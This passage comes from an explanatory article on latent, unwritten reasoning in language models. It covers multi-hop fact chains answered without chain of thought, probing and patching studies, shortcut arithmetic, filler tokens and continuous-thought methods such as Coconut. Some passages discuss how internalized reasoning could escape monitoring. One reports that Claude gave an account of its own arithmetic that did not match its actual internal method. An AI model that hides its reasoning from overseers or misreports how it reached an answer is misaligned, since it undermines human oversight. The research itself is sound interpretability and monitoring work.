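The same idea may explain some of the earlier results. Ordinary text often mentions a person's country and then something about that country, so a model gets a lot of practice using countries as bridges. It probably gets much less practice with years. Facts about Scala would also have served as second hops many times during pretraining, whereas an invented birthplace never had. Nobody has tested these explanations directly.

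Longer chains don't always follow the order the account predicts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, examined questions with up to four hops. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to a four-hop question first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge at layer 5.6. They suggest that the model recalls likely answers early, from their association with the question's words, and selects among them later. They didn't see this reversal in two-hop questions, where the evidence for sequential lookups is strongest.

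### Newer models do much better

Most of these studies used models that are weak by current standards. In January 2026, a researcher published tests of stronger models on a new set of questions in which the link between facts is a number. One asks which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Hardly any text connects Tesla to radon in this way, and always giving the most common answer would get less than 5% of the questions right.

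| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got their scores with filler tokens, a count from 1 to 300 after the question. Without them, Gemini got 46% and 18%. No model did much better than chance on four hops. The questions were fair, since Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the single facts and got 96.8% of the full questions right when it could reason in writing. But Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4 when it had to answer directly, so progress wasn't steady.

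The Gemini scores are somewhat less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. To compensate, the researcher supplied the start of its reply and marked any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but the service could still have hidden some reasoning. The researcher put the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%, partly because Gemini failed at four hops, where it should have helped most.

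In another version, the prompt contained a table of the possible facts for each hop. With the question and tables repeated several times, Opus 4.5 got every two-hop and three-hop question right and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Models seem much better at chaining facts they are given than facts they have to recall from their weights, which matches what Balesni and colleagues found with facts in the prompt.

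A single question can give a misleading impression of progress. In 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written reasoning, and proposed two questions as tests. The easier one asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right all 128 times. The harder one asks which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Opus 4.5 never got this right. Gemini got it right 80% of the time, again with the count to 300, but correctly answered only 36% of a larger set of similar questions.

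### A chain that ends in a chemical element

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains. In September 2026, another researcher gave 24 prompts to Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol and told both to answer immediately. Each model gave 540 answers, at least 20 per prompt, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any of them. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

The most informative prompts are four versions of one question. The longest starts from Albert Einstein and takes six steps:

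1. Einstein's birthplace is Ulm.
2. The longest river through Ulm is the Danube.
3. The national capital farthest down the Danube is Belgrade.
4. Belgrade's international airport bears the name of the inventor Nikola Tesla.
5. "Tesla" has five letters.
6. The element with atomic number 5 is boron.

The shorter versions start further down the chain, so the model has fewer steps to work out:

| The question starts from | Steps left | Astra | Sol | Answers per model |
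|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

The models probably didn't memorize the answers, because the researcher made up many of the questions and people have little reason to mention Einstein's birthplace and boron together. Guessing is a more serious concern, because most surnames have four to nine letters, which leaves only six likely elements, from beryllium to fluorine. Lucky guesses could account for some of Sol's 30% on the shortest version and Astra's 20% on the longest.

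Astra probably used at least part of the chain, rather than skipping the geography and picking Tesla as a famous inventor with an airport named after him. If it had skipped the geography, starting the question from Einstein instead of Belgrade shouldn't have mattered much, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 20%.

The difference between 62% and 70% is only four answers out of 50, which could easily be chance, but the fall from 62% to 20% is too large for that. More importantly, asking one question 50 times shows how reliably a model answers that question but gives little evidence of how it would do on others. The researcher also picked the most instructive prompts after seeing the results, so they may not be typical.

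Accuracy depends on more than the number of hops. Another prompt asks for the most famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. The grain is rice and the physicist is Richard Feynman. Astra got this right all 20 times and Sol never did. A longer version describes Japan by its flag instead of mentioning sake, and Astra was still right every time. Adding Einstein's birthplace to the other chain had lowered Astra's accuracy by 42 percentage points. An extra hop may therefore have little effect on accuracy when the fact is very familiar and the rest of the chain is easy.

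The researcher roughly estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, compared with two or three for Sol. A broader set of tests, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, also found a clear improvement on sequential tasks, including chains of lookups. The improvement may be related to Astra running some of its layers more than once. Even so, the researcher thinks that a person who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer the chain questions that Astra gets wrong.

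## Does a model that answers at once work through the steps or take a shortcut?

When a model like GPT-6 Astra correctly answers a question that requires combining several facts, the answer alone doesn't show whether it worked through the steps or used a pattern that happens to give the same result. The difference matters for internalization because a pattern can stop working when the question changes slightly. To tell the two apart, researchers have to examine the model's activations or change the question and see how the answer changes.

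### How researchers look for hidden steps

Suppose E = 8, D = E − 5 and C = D + 2. A model that works through the steps has to compute D = 3 to get C = 5. Researchers can look for this step with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the value of D from the model's hidden states. They train the probe on hidden states recorded at one layer as the model runs on many versions of the problem. If the probe also predicts D on new problems, the hidden states contain information about D.

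Finding D with a probe doesn't mean the model uses it, as the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) also stresses. A failed probe doesn't prove that D is missing either, because the model may store it at another position or in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

To test whether the model uses the value, researchers can replace its internal representation of D = 3 with one for D = 7. A model that relies on D should then answer 9. Yao and colleagues used a common version of this method, activation patching, to copy a model's internal state from one question into another. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of test to study which continuous thoughts an answer depends on. The answer may stay the same because the model has a second copy of D or another route to the answer, and it may change because the replacement carried more than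 D, such as part of the new answer.

An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a probe can find a representation the model isn't using for its current task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, with several tasks. They could read the name of the language from the model's activations about equally often in every task. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations, the model said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

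The remaining method is to change the problem without changing its logic, for example by reordering the equations. This works even on closed models. If accuracy falls, the model depended on something besides the logic. But a change that makes no difference to a person working on paper can make the problem much harder for a model that answers in one pass.

### A model that succeeds without visible steps

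In *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, Yijiong Yu (2024) probed two models on problems like the one above, with up to five lines. One was Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to answer directly. The other was a Mistral 7B model trained with Deng, Choi and Shieber's method to leave out its steps. The probes used the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

In Qwen, the starting value and the final answer were detectable, but hardly any of the values in between were, especially in longer problems. Yu suspected that the model was guessing from experience. In Mistral, the intermediate values appeared one after another in higher and higher layers. On five-step problems, the model ran out of layers before it reached the last two steps.

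Yet the model with the visible steps was much less accurate:

| Model | Steps | Original | Equations reversed | Numbers divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trained | 3 | 78.2% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| Mistral, trained | 5 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen, prompted | 3 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen, prompted | 5 | 65.2% | 14.9% | 59.1% |

The answers to the original problems were whole numbers from 0 to 19, so guessing would be right about 5% of the time. Qwen was right 65% of the time, and the numbers were random, so it must have calculated something.

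The model may have calculated the steps somewhere the probes didn't look. As it processes the text, it can work out D at the end of the line that defines D, and C at the end of the next line, so the results would be at those positions rather than at the last token. The reversed problems fit this explanation. They begin with A = B − 1 and give E = 8 last, and since each position can draw only on earlier ones, the model can't work out any line until it reaches the end. Yu regards the reversed problems as no harder than the originals. That is true for models that write their steps, which got nearly all of them right, but the reversed problems are harder for a model that has to answer at once.

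Dividing the numbers by 10, which doesn't change the order, hardly affected Qwen. But it cut Mistral's accuracy on three-step problems from 78% to 10%, even though Mistral had learned to compute the steps in order. A model can therefore go through the right steps and still depend heavily on the format of the problem.

### When a model just adds up the numbers

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) also controlled the training data in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from random weights on addition and subtraction problems with one to five steps. The numbers wrap around at 23, like the hours on a 23-hour clock.

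At first, every problem listed its lines in the order needed to solve it. The model solved every test problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones, which were longer than any in its training data.

Activation patching showed that this model worked step by step. When the researchers changed the first number in a problem, the effect appeared at the end of each line in turn, in higher and higher layers. They then changed the numbers in the first two lines but kept the second line's result the same. For example, a = 4 + 6 and d = a + 5 give d = 15, and so do a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10. The effect now faded after the second line, so the later lines were using its result and not the original numbers. In another test, the model failed completely when each position had access to only the current line, and recovered quickly once it also had access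 to the previous line's result.

They then trained a model on the same problems with the lines shuffled. It got only about 40% of five-step problems right, even when the test problems were in the helpful order. Most of its errors had the same cause. Accuracy on five-step problems depended on how many lines subtracted a variable:

| Lines that subtract a variable | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
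| Accuracy | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Guessing would give about 4%. The paper's own example shows what goes wrong:

| Line | Step by step | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| m = 16 − 5 | m = 11 | 16 − 5 |
| z = 11 − m | z = 11 − 11 = 0 | + 11 |
| b = z + 22 | b = 0 + 22 = **22** | + 22 = **44** |

The shortcut ignores the variables and adds up the numbers with whatever sign stands in front of them. Here that gives 44, or 21 on the 23-hour clock, and both are wrong. The shortcut fails because the second line subtracts m, which reverses the signs of the 16 and the 5 that went into m. If the second line were z = m − 11, the shortcut would give the right answer, 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22.

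Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in four large models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% when no line subtracted a variable to about 30% when two did. It was more accurate on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, so the number of steps was a poor guide to difficulty.

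The shortcut may also explain part of Qwen's success in Yu's study. Those problems never subtract a variable, so adding up the numbers always gives the right answer, with no intermediate values for a probe to find. But the shortcut can't explain all of Qwen's success, because it works equally well in any order, and Qwen did much worse on long problems when the equations were reversed. The shortcut may have been enough on three-step problems, where the order mattered little.

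### Middle steps that the answer depends on

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found clearer evidence of hidden steps in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied it with a more readable replacement model, which imitates the original using 30 million features. Features are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognizable concepts, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each feature increases or decreases others and the final output. They then tested the graph by changing the same features in the original model.

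In one example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the state to find the capital. They also found a shortcut operating alongside these two steps, so the same answer can come from both reasoning and association. Liu and colleagues found that the early associations they had identified influenced the answer more in weaker models and on longer chains.

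For 36 + 59, Claude used two parallel routes:

1. One route estimated the size of the sum, at about 92.
2. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5.

Together these give 95. This method is sound, though it isn't how schools teach addition. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so if the estimate is off by less than five, the nearest one is always the right answer. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

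The model also uses the route for the last digit outside written sums. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A volume 0 would have appeared in 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

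These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model did.

The 2026 Anthropic study tested more questions using the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction in a model's activations for each word in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely, on average across many texts, to produce the word now or later. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-hop questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

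The direction for "ant" might already have contained a trace of the number 6. To check this, the researchers also swapped the numbers directly. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model used the animal to look up the number. The failed swaps are harder to interpret. The model may have had another route to the answer, or the lens may have captured the middle step badly.

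The lens also showed the steps of a longer calculation in order. Opus 4.5 answered 49 for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the leading value was 21, then 42, then 49 in successively higher layers. When the researchers removed the most active of these word directions from Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero, but it could still classify text and recall simple facts. On GSM8K, accuracy fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because the text served as its working memory.

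### How far ahead the hidden states look

If a model could work out the whole solution before writing anything, its chain of thought would add little and should be easy to remove. So researchers have also looked for signs of the outcome in the hidden states of models that do write their steps.

Probes can easily exaggerate how much a model plans. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need to plan, but a probe could predict many of the later numbers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore counts an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce a particular later word and to write text that leads up to that word.

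The simplest test uses the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already have selected the noun. Among five Qwen3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got "an" right more than 80% of the time. Strengthening the features for the planned noun made the right article much more likely where a model had failed, so these features influenced the choice.

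The Qwen3 models planned much less over longer distances. The larger ones produced a rhyme for more than half of a set of couplets, but they didn't shape the line to lead up to the rhyme. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes did. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the next line, which ended with that word. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

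Choosing a rhyme in advance is much easier than solving a problem in advance. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026, earlier titled *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*), Xu, Yu and colleagues trained probes to predict the final answer from hidden states throughout the chain of thought. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on the tasks.

One task was to say whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The models went through the sequence digit by digit. With one digit left to count, the probe for the smaller model gave the right answer a probability of 51%, about chance. After the last digit, this rose to 97%. The result for Qwen3-32B was almost the same. Neither model seems to have worked out the answer even one digit early, although the whole sequence was in the prompt.

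On questions that depend mainly on knowledge, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the chain. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without a chain, so Xu and colleagues regard them as a rough impression rather than the result of a finished plan. The probes also predicted the chain's length well on the counting task, but only because a longer sequence takes longer to count, so this isn't good evidence of a plan either.

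These results don't show the most a model could do without writing, because a model that is free to write has little need to work ahead silently. For the counting task, however, Xu and colleagues also tested direct answers, which were close to chance. On that task, then, the model used the written steps to work out an answer it didn't already have.

These early signals can still help decide when to skip the chain. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B answer directly whenever a probe on its first five tokens was confident enough. On average across tasks, the model skipped the chain on only 2.8% of questions, and accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points. It skipped the chain on 16% of the questions in a common-sense test and on none of the counting problems. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers. Still, it is a first step toward telling which questions need the full chain, a problem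 that Tsilivis and colleagues' models left open.

### Is a shortcut that always works a form of reasoning?

Lin and colleagues contrast shortcuts with "true reasoning", by which they mean keeping track of the variables and computing each result. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) applies a similar standard to Claude's addition and calls the lookup of "about 36 plus about 60" a shortcut that bypasses the full algorithm.

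One argument for this view is that a model can reuse an intermediate result. In the 2026 Anthropic study, replacing "France" with "China" in the activations changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, because all three used the same representation. A direct link from Dallas to Austin would not help a model name the largest river in Texas. Another argument is that a pattern can work on some problems and fail on similar-looking ones, as one did when a line subtracted a variable.

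The opposing view is that no particular order of steps is essential. People also remember that 6 + 9 is 15 without working it out, which doesn't mean they can't add. Lin and colleagues' own example has a correct solution that skips a step. The lines z = 11 − m and b = z + 22 combine into b = 33 − m, and with m = 11 this gives 22. Any two lines of this kind combine into a single line that keeps or reverses the sign of a variable and then adds a number. A model could therefore combine the lines in pairs, like the shuffled cups, and always get the right answer. It would never compute z, so a probe for z would find nothing.

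The second view is the more convincing account of what makes a method good. Yu's Mistral model computed the expected steps but failed when the numbers had decimal points, whereas a model that combined lines correctly would succeed despite skipping steps. The shortcut in Lin and colleagues' model was faulty because it lost track of signs, not because it left out z. But ordinary test scores may not reveal such a fault. That model scored 92% on five-step problems without subtracted variables, so it would have appeared able to reason on a test made up only of those problems.

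Success on a different kind of task is therefore better evidence. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trained Qwen3 models to reason silently on artificial problems that gradually required them to look further ahead. These models did better on 11 tests in ordinary language than models given the same amount of training without the gradual increase. The largest gains were in multi-step deduction, including 14.3 percentage points on one test for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A shortcut that worked only on the artificial problems would be unlikely to produce such gains, but the gains don't show which method the models learned.

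Whether a model uses the expected steps still matters for monitoring it. Researchers could find "spider" and 21 because they knew what to look for. If training leads a model to combine steps differently, its answers may be just as reliable, but its intermediate results may no longer match anything a person would think to check.

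## Do blank tokens or continuous vectors replace written steps?

A model that skips its written steps also skips the computation used to produce them. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, and continuous thoughts, which feed the hidden state back as the next input, are both meant to keep some of that computation without the words. But the two methods add different kinds of computation.

### Why dots add width but not depth

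Suppose an 80-layer model reads a question followed by 100 dots. Every layer computes a vector at each dot, so the model has 8,000 extra vectors. But the dots add no more depth than a longer question would, because a result can reach a later dot only by going up a layer. The longest chain of dependent steps is still 80 layers, compared with about 8,000 if the model had written 100 tokens of working, because each written token can carry a result back to the first layer. Dots can't do this, so it makes no difference whether the model or the user types them.

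Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) point out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that the extra width from dots has a theoretical limit. A model with a fixed number of layers stays inside the complexity class TC0 even with a polynomial number of dots. If tracking five shuffled cups lies outside TC0, as nearly all theorists believe, then such a model can't track them through arbitrarily long sequences of shuffles.

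Within that limit, dots do help. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) proved that models whose numbers have a constant number of bits can solve only some of the problems in AC0 without extra tokens, but can solve all of them with a polynomial number of extra tokens. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proved that models with logarithmic precision, also with a polynomial number of extra tokens, can solve exactly the problems in TC0. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), these results hold for different types of attention and different widths.

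### Pauses and dots in small models

In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained models of 130 million and one billion parameters with a special pause token. During pretraining, they inserted the token at random places, amounting to 10% of each text. During fine-tuning, they put 10 or 50 pauses after each question and ignored the model's output until the last pause.

The larger model outperformed one trained without pauses on eight of nine tasks. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, and 8 points on a common-sense test, but only one point on GSM8K, from 7.5% to 8.5%. When Goyal and colleagues added pauses only during fine-tuning, the gains were smaller and appeared on about five tasks, and the GSM8K score fell. A model apparently has to learn to use the extra positions, and at this size they helped little with multi-step arithmetic.

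Pfau and colleagues chose a task where dots should matter most, called 3SUM. The model must determine whether any three entries in a list add up to zero in every column, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. The model can use a separate dot for each pair of entries. One layer adds the pair, the next searches for a third entry that brings every column to zero, and the answer position then checks whether any dot found one. This takes three rounds whether there are four entries or forty, although the number of pairs grows from 6 to 780.

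A four-layer model solved problems with 12 entries perfectly when it had dots. Without them, it got 66% right, which is close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data.

The model didn't learn this method from dots alone. When it was trained only on dots and answers, its accuracy on 14 entries stayed at about 71%, the same as without dots. The successful models also trained on written chains that listed the sum of every pair, a calculation that can be done in parallel across the dots. Pfau and colleagues then tried chains closer to human reasoning, where each result determines what to check next. In eight of nine runs, the models learned nothing from these chains that they could use with dots. Most written reasoning is of this second kind, so there was little reason to expect ordinary language models to benefit from filler, and tests in 2023 had found that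 Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not.

### Filler tokens in frontier models

Newer models do benefit, without any special training. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested this on 907 fairly easy competition problems and on generated arithmetic with six to eight numbers. The prompt told the model to answer immediately and added a count, "1 2 3" and so on, after the problem. Similar tests covered the chains of facts linked by numbers described earlier and, later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra:

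| Model | Test | Filler | Score without filler | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition problems | Count to 300 | 45% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Generated arithmetic | Count to 100 | 47% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Two hops | Count to 300 | 17% | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Two hops | Count to 300 | 46% | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Three hops | Count to 300 | 18% | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Competition problems | Count to 500 | 77% | 12 |

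Astra's improvement cuts its errors on those problems by more than half. The content of the filler hardly matters. Opus 4.5 did about as well with dots or 300 words of dummy Latin as with counting. It also reached 51% when the prompt repeated the problem five times. For weaker models, repeating the problem works more reliably than filler, perhaps because the model can use the whole first copy while processing the second.

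Two results suggest that the extra text does more than change how the model treats the prompt, for example by making the question seem hard. Opus 4.5 gained just as much when the prompt called the numbers "distractor tokens". The gain also grows with the amount of filler. For Astra, it was 2 points with a count to 10, 6.5 with 50, 9.5 with 100 and 12.4 with 500. If the filler only changed how the model treated the prompt, the gain would probably not rise so smoothly with the length of the count.

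The gain then levels off. Astra did no better with 1,000 than with 500, and Opus 4.5 got 51% with 300 and 50% with 3,000. This is expected if filler adds room for computation but no further steps. Greenblatt estimates that filler lets the models able to use it solve problems that take people about 1.3 times as long.

Filler doesn't help every model or every task. Claude Opus 3, from 2024, is the first model with a measurable benefit, and GPT-4.1 showed no clear gain on either of Greenblatt's tests. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 53% to 32% with filler but rose to 68% when the prompt repeated the problem. The drop may come from the workaround used to suppress that model's reasoning. Astra lost 14 points on a small set of numerical questions about scheming when the count went to 10, but gained about 4 points on GPQA's science questions when it went to 500.

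Greenblatt regards mathematics as unusually serial, so the gains on it are surprising. But the problems contain a lot of arithmetic, and a model can work out parts of a product such as 47 × 36 in parallel. Greenblatt's results are consistent with filler helping only with the arithmetic.

### What the model computes at the blank positions

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the prompt gives a set of equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79. The model has to find 102, then 81, then 243, then 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller when the models had to recall two atomic numbers and add them, with DeepSeek V3 improving from 21% to 24% and Kimi K2 from 27% to 36%.

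To see where the values appear, the researchers used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to hidden states from earlier layers. They compared three conditions on the equations:

- With no filler, the values appeared at the answer position, the first ones in lower layers and the last ones in higher layers.
- With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but spread across the dots.
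- With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

The model with dots was therefore still doing a single pass, but over more token positions. It sometimes solves these equations without filler, so the whole chain must fit within its layers, and the dots seem to make each step more reliable. Results from the addition task suggest how. Without filler, traces of the two atomic numbers were weak and hard to tell apart. With filler, the first number was clearest at the early dots and the second at later ones, and their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still present but the sum was missing.

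Brauer and colleagues also replaced the stored vectors at the dots with those from a similar question with a different middle value. This changed 35% of the answers to the equations, and in 6% of cases the model gave the other question's answer. The dots therefore influence the result, although the model can also draw on the original question directly.

Outsiders can read much of this computation, which is encouraging for monitoring. The researchers gave another language model the words that the logit lens found at the dots and asked it to pick out the intermediate values. Without being told the correct values, it recovered 82% to 94% of them. But the intermediate values in these tasks are clear and consist of single numbers or names, so they are much easier to decode than a plan or an argument.

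### Coconut: using the hidden state as the next input

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, trained models to use continuous thoughts. Their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), works like this:

1. The model reads the question and a marker that starts the silent phase.
2. Its hidden state at the marker becomes the input at the next position.
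3. The model runs all its layers on that input, and the new hidden state becomes the input after that.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a second marker ends the silent phase and the model writes its answer in words.

Unlike dots, continuous thoughts are computed one after another. With six of them, a 12-layer model makes seven passes in a row, so a chain of steps can run through 84 layers. Each thought can also carry much more than the about 17 bits in a word choice, because it is a vector of hundreds of numbers.

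The training replaces written steps with continuous thoughts in stages. With two thoughts per step, as Hao and colleagues used for word problems, the calculation of 47 × 36 would change as follows, where ● is a continuous thought:

| Stage | Between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47 × 6 = 282, 47 × 30 = 1410, 282 + 1410 = 1692 |
| 1 | ● ● 47 × 30 = 1410, 282 + 1410 = 1692 |
| 2 | ● ● ● ● 282 + 1410 = 1692 |
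| 3 | ● ● ● ● ● ● |

At each stage, the training program checks only the text that remains, so the first two thoughts only have to help the model predict what comes next and need not represent 282. The schedule is based on stepwise internalization, which deletes the steps without replacing them.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on GSM8K and on two sets of artificial logic questions. In ProsQA, the harder set, the model reads statements like "every yumpus is a rempus" and has to find a path through them, avoiding many dead ends.

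| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Stepwise internalization | 30.0% | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Coconut's stages, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's stages, nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Answers only, with pause tokens | 16.4% | 77.7% | 75.9% |
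| Continuous thoughts from the start, no stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

On GSM8K, with the same training stages, pause tokens added 2.5 points and continuous thoughts added 12.5, so most of the benefit came from running the steps in sequence (depth) rather than from extra parallel computation (width). Coconut scored only about four points higher than stepwise internalization, probably because stepwise internalization removes the text more gradually. Coconut was still nine points below written steps.

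The bottom row is consistent with the theory of hidden steps. A model that had continuous thoughts but was never trained on the written steps did no better than a model trained on answers alone. The continuous thoughts provided extra depth, but the model didn't learn to use it.

### Matching the state just before the answer

*CODI* (2025) replaces the stages with distillation. One model learns two tasks at the same time. As the teacher, it writes out the steps and then the answer. As the student, it produces a fixed number of continuous thoughts and then the answer. The training program also compares the two at the token just before the answer and moves the student's hidden states there closer to the teacher's. By that point the teacher has read its own working, so its hidden states should contain whatever it needs from the steps. The quantity that training minimizes is a weighted sum of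 three errors:

L = α · L(teacher) + β · L(student) + γ · L(match)

In tests by Solgi and colleagues on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, CODI scored 56% on GSM8K, compared with 58% for written steps, 45% for Coconut and 31% for training on answers alone.

In principle, adding more continuous thoughts gives a model more depth. Hao and colleagues found that two per step worked better than one. But *SIM-CoT* found that training often becomes unstable and collapses as the number grows. The vectors become nearly alike and no longer stand for different steps. The paper attributes this to methods like Coconut and CODI not supervising what each thought contains.

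Its remedy is a second network, used only during training, that learns to write each step from the matching continuous thought. If the second thought doesn't contain 1410, the network can't write "47 × 30 = 1410", and the error helps correct the thought. This raised Coconut's accuracy on GPT-2 by 8.2 points, to slightly above that of written steps, and CODI's on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by 3 points. A similar extra target had greatly shortened training on parity. The network can also translate the thoughts into words for people to inspect, though it may miss anything in them that the written steps didn't contain.

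### Can one vector hold several solutions?

Hao and colleagues also argue that a continuous thought might keep several possibilities open at once, as in a breadth-first search, which explores a tree level by level. A model that writes out its steps has to choose one word and continue from it. In one ProsQA question, the search starts from "Alex", which has four possible next steps. When made to continue in words after one continuous thought, the model gave its first choice, "lempus", a probability of 33%. After two thoughts, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which a model already committed to "lempus" could not have reached because it is on a different branch.

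There are good theoretical reasons to want vectors that hold several reasoning paths at once. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes how choosing a token commits the model to one path, which keeps the calculation precise but risks an early mistake. Hao and colleagues also cite later theoretical work showing that such vectors can be more efficient than written steps on certain tasks.

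But Hao and colleagues' own scores don't show that the model needs such a search. On ProsQA, a model trained in the same stages but without continuous thoughts got 95.5%, against 97.0% for Coconut, even though it had no vectors to carry a search from one round to the next. They acknowledge that computing capacity may not be what limits models on these questions. The large improvement over written steps seems to come mainly from the staged training.

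Other evidence is also unfavourable. Soft Thinking, a method that needs no training, feeds the model a weighted mixture of likely next words, such as 60% of one and 40% of another. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites an analysis in which the most likely word dominated the predictions, as though the model had chosen only that word. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) proposes that the mixture collapses because pretraining teaches a model to commit to a single token. The same paper found that, in models trained from scratch with continuous thoughts, success depended on the width of the vectors and not on the number of layers. This makes sense if a vector needs room to keep several candidates apart.

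In experiments that *Rationale Distribution Distillation* also cites, neither Coconut nor CODI gained anything from training on additional correct solutions to each problem. Such training might be expected to help if continuous thoughts could hold several solutions. A model built and trained for it can probably represent several options in one vector, but there is little sign that ordinary language models with continuous thoughts use this ability to search.

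### Do continuous thoughts follow the steps?

A model may not use one round per step, even when it has enough rounds for every step. Li and colleagues found that removing a single continuous thought can change the answer, and that an early thought can affect several later ones without going through the thoughts in between.

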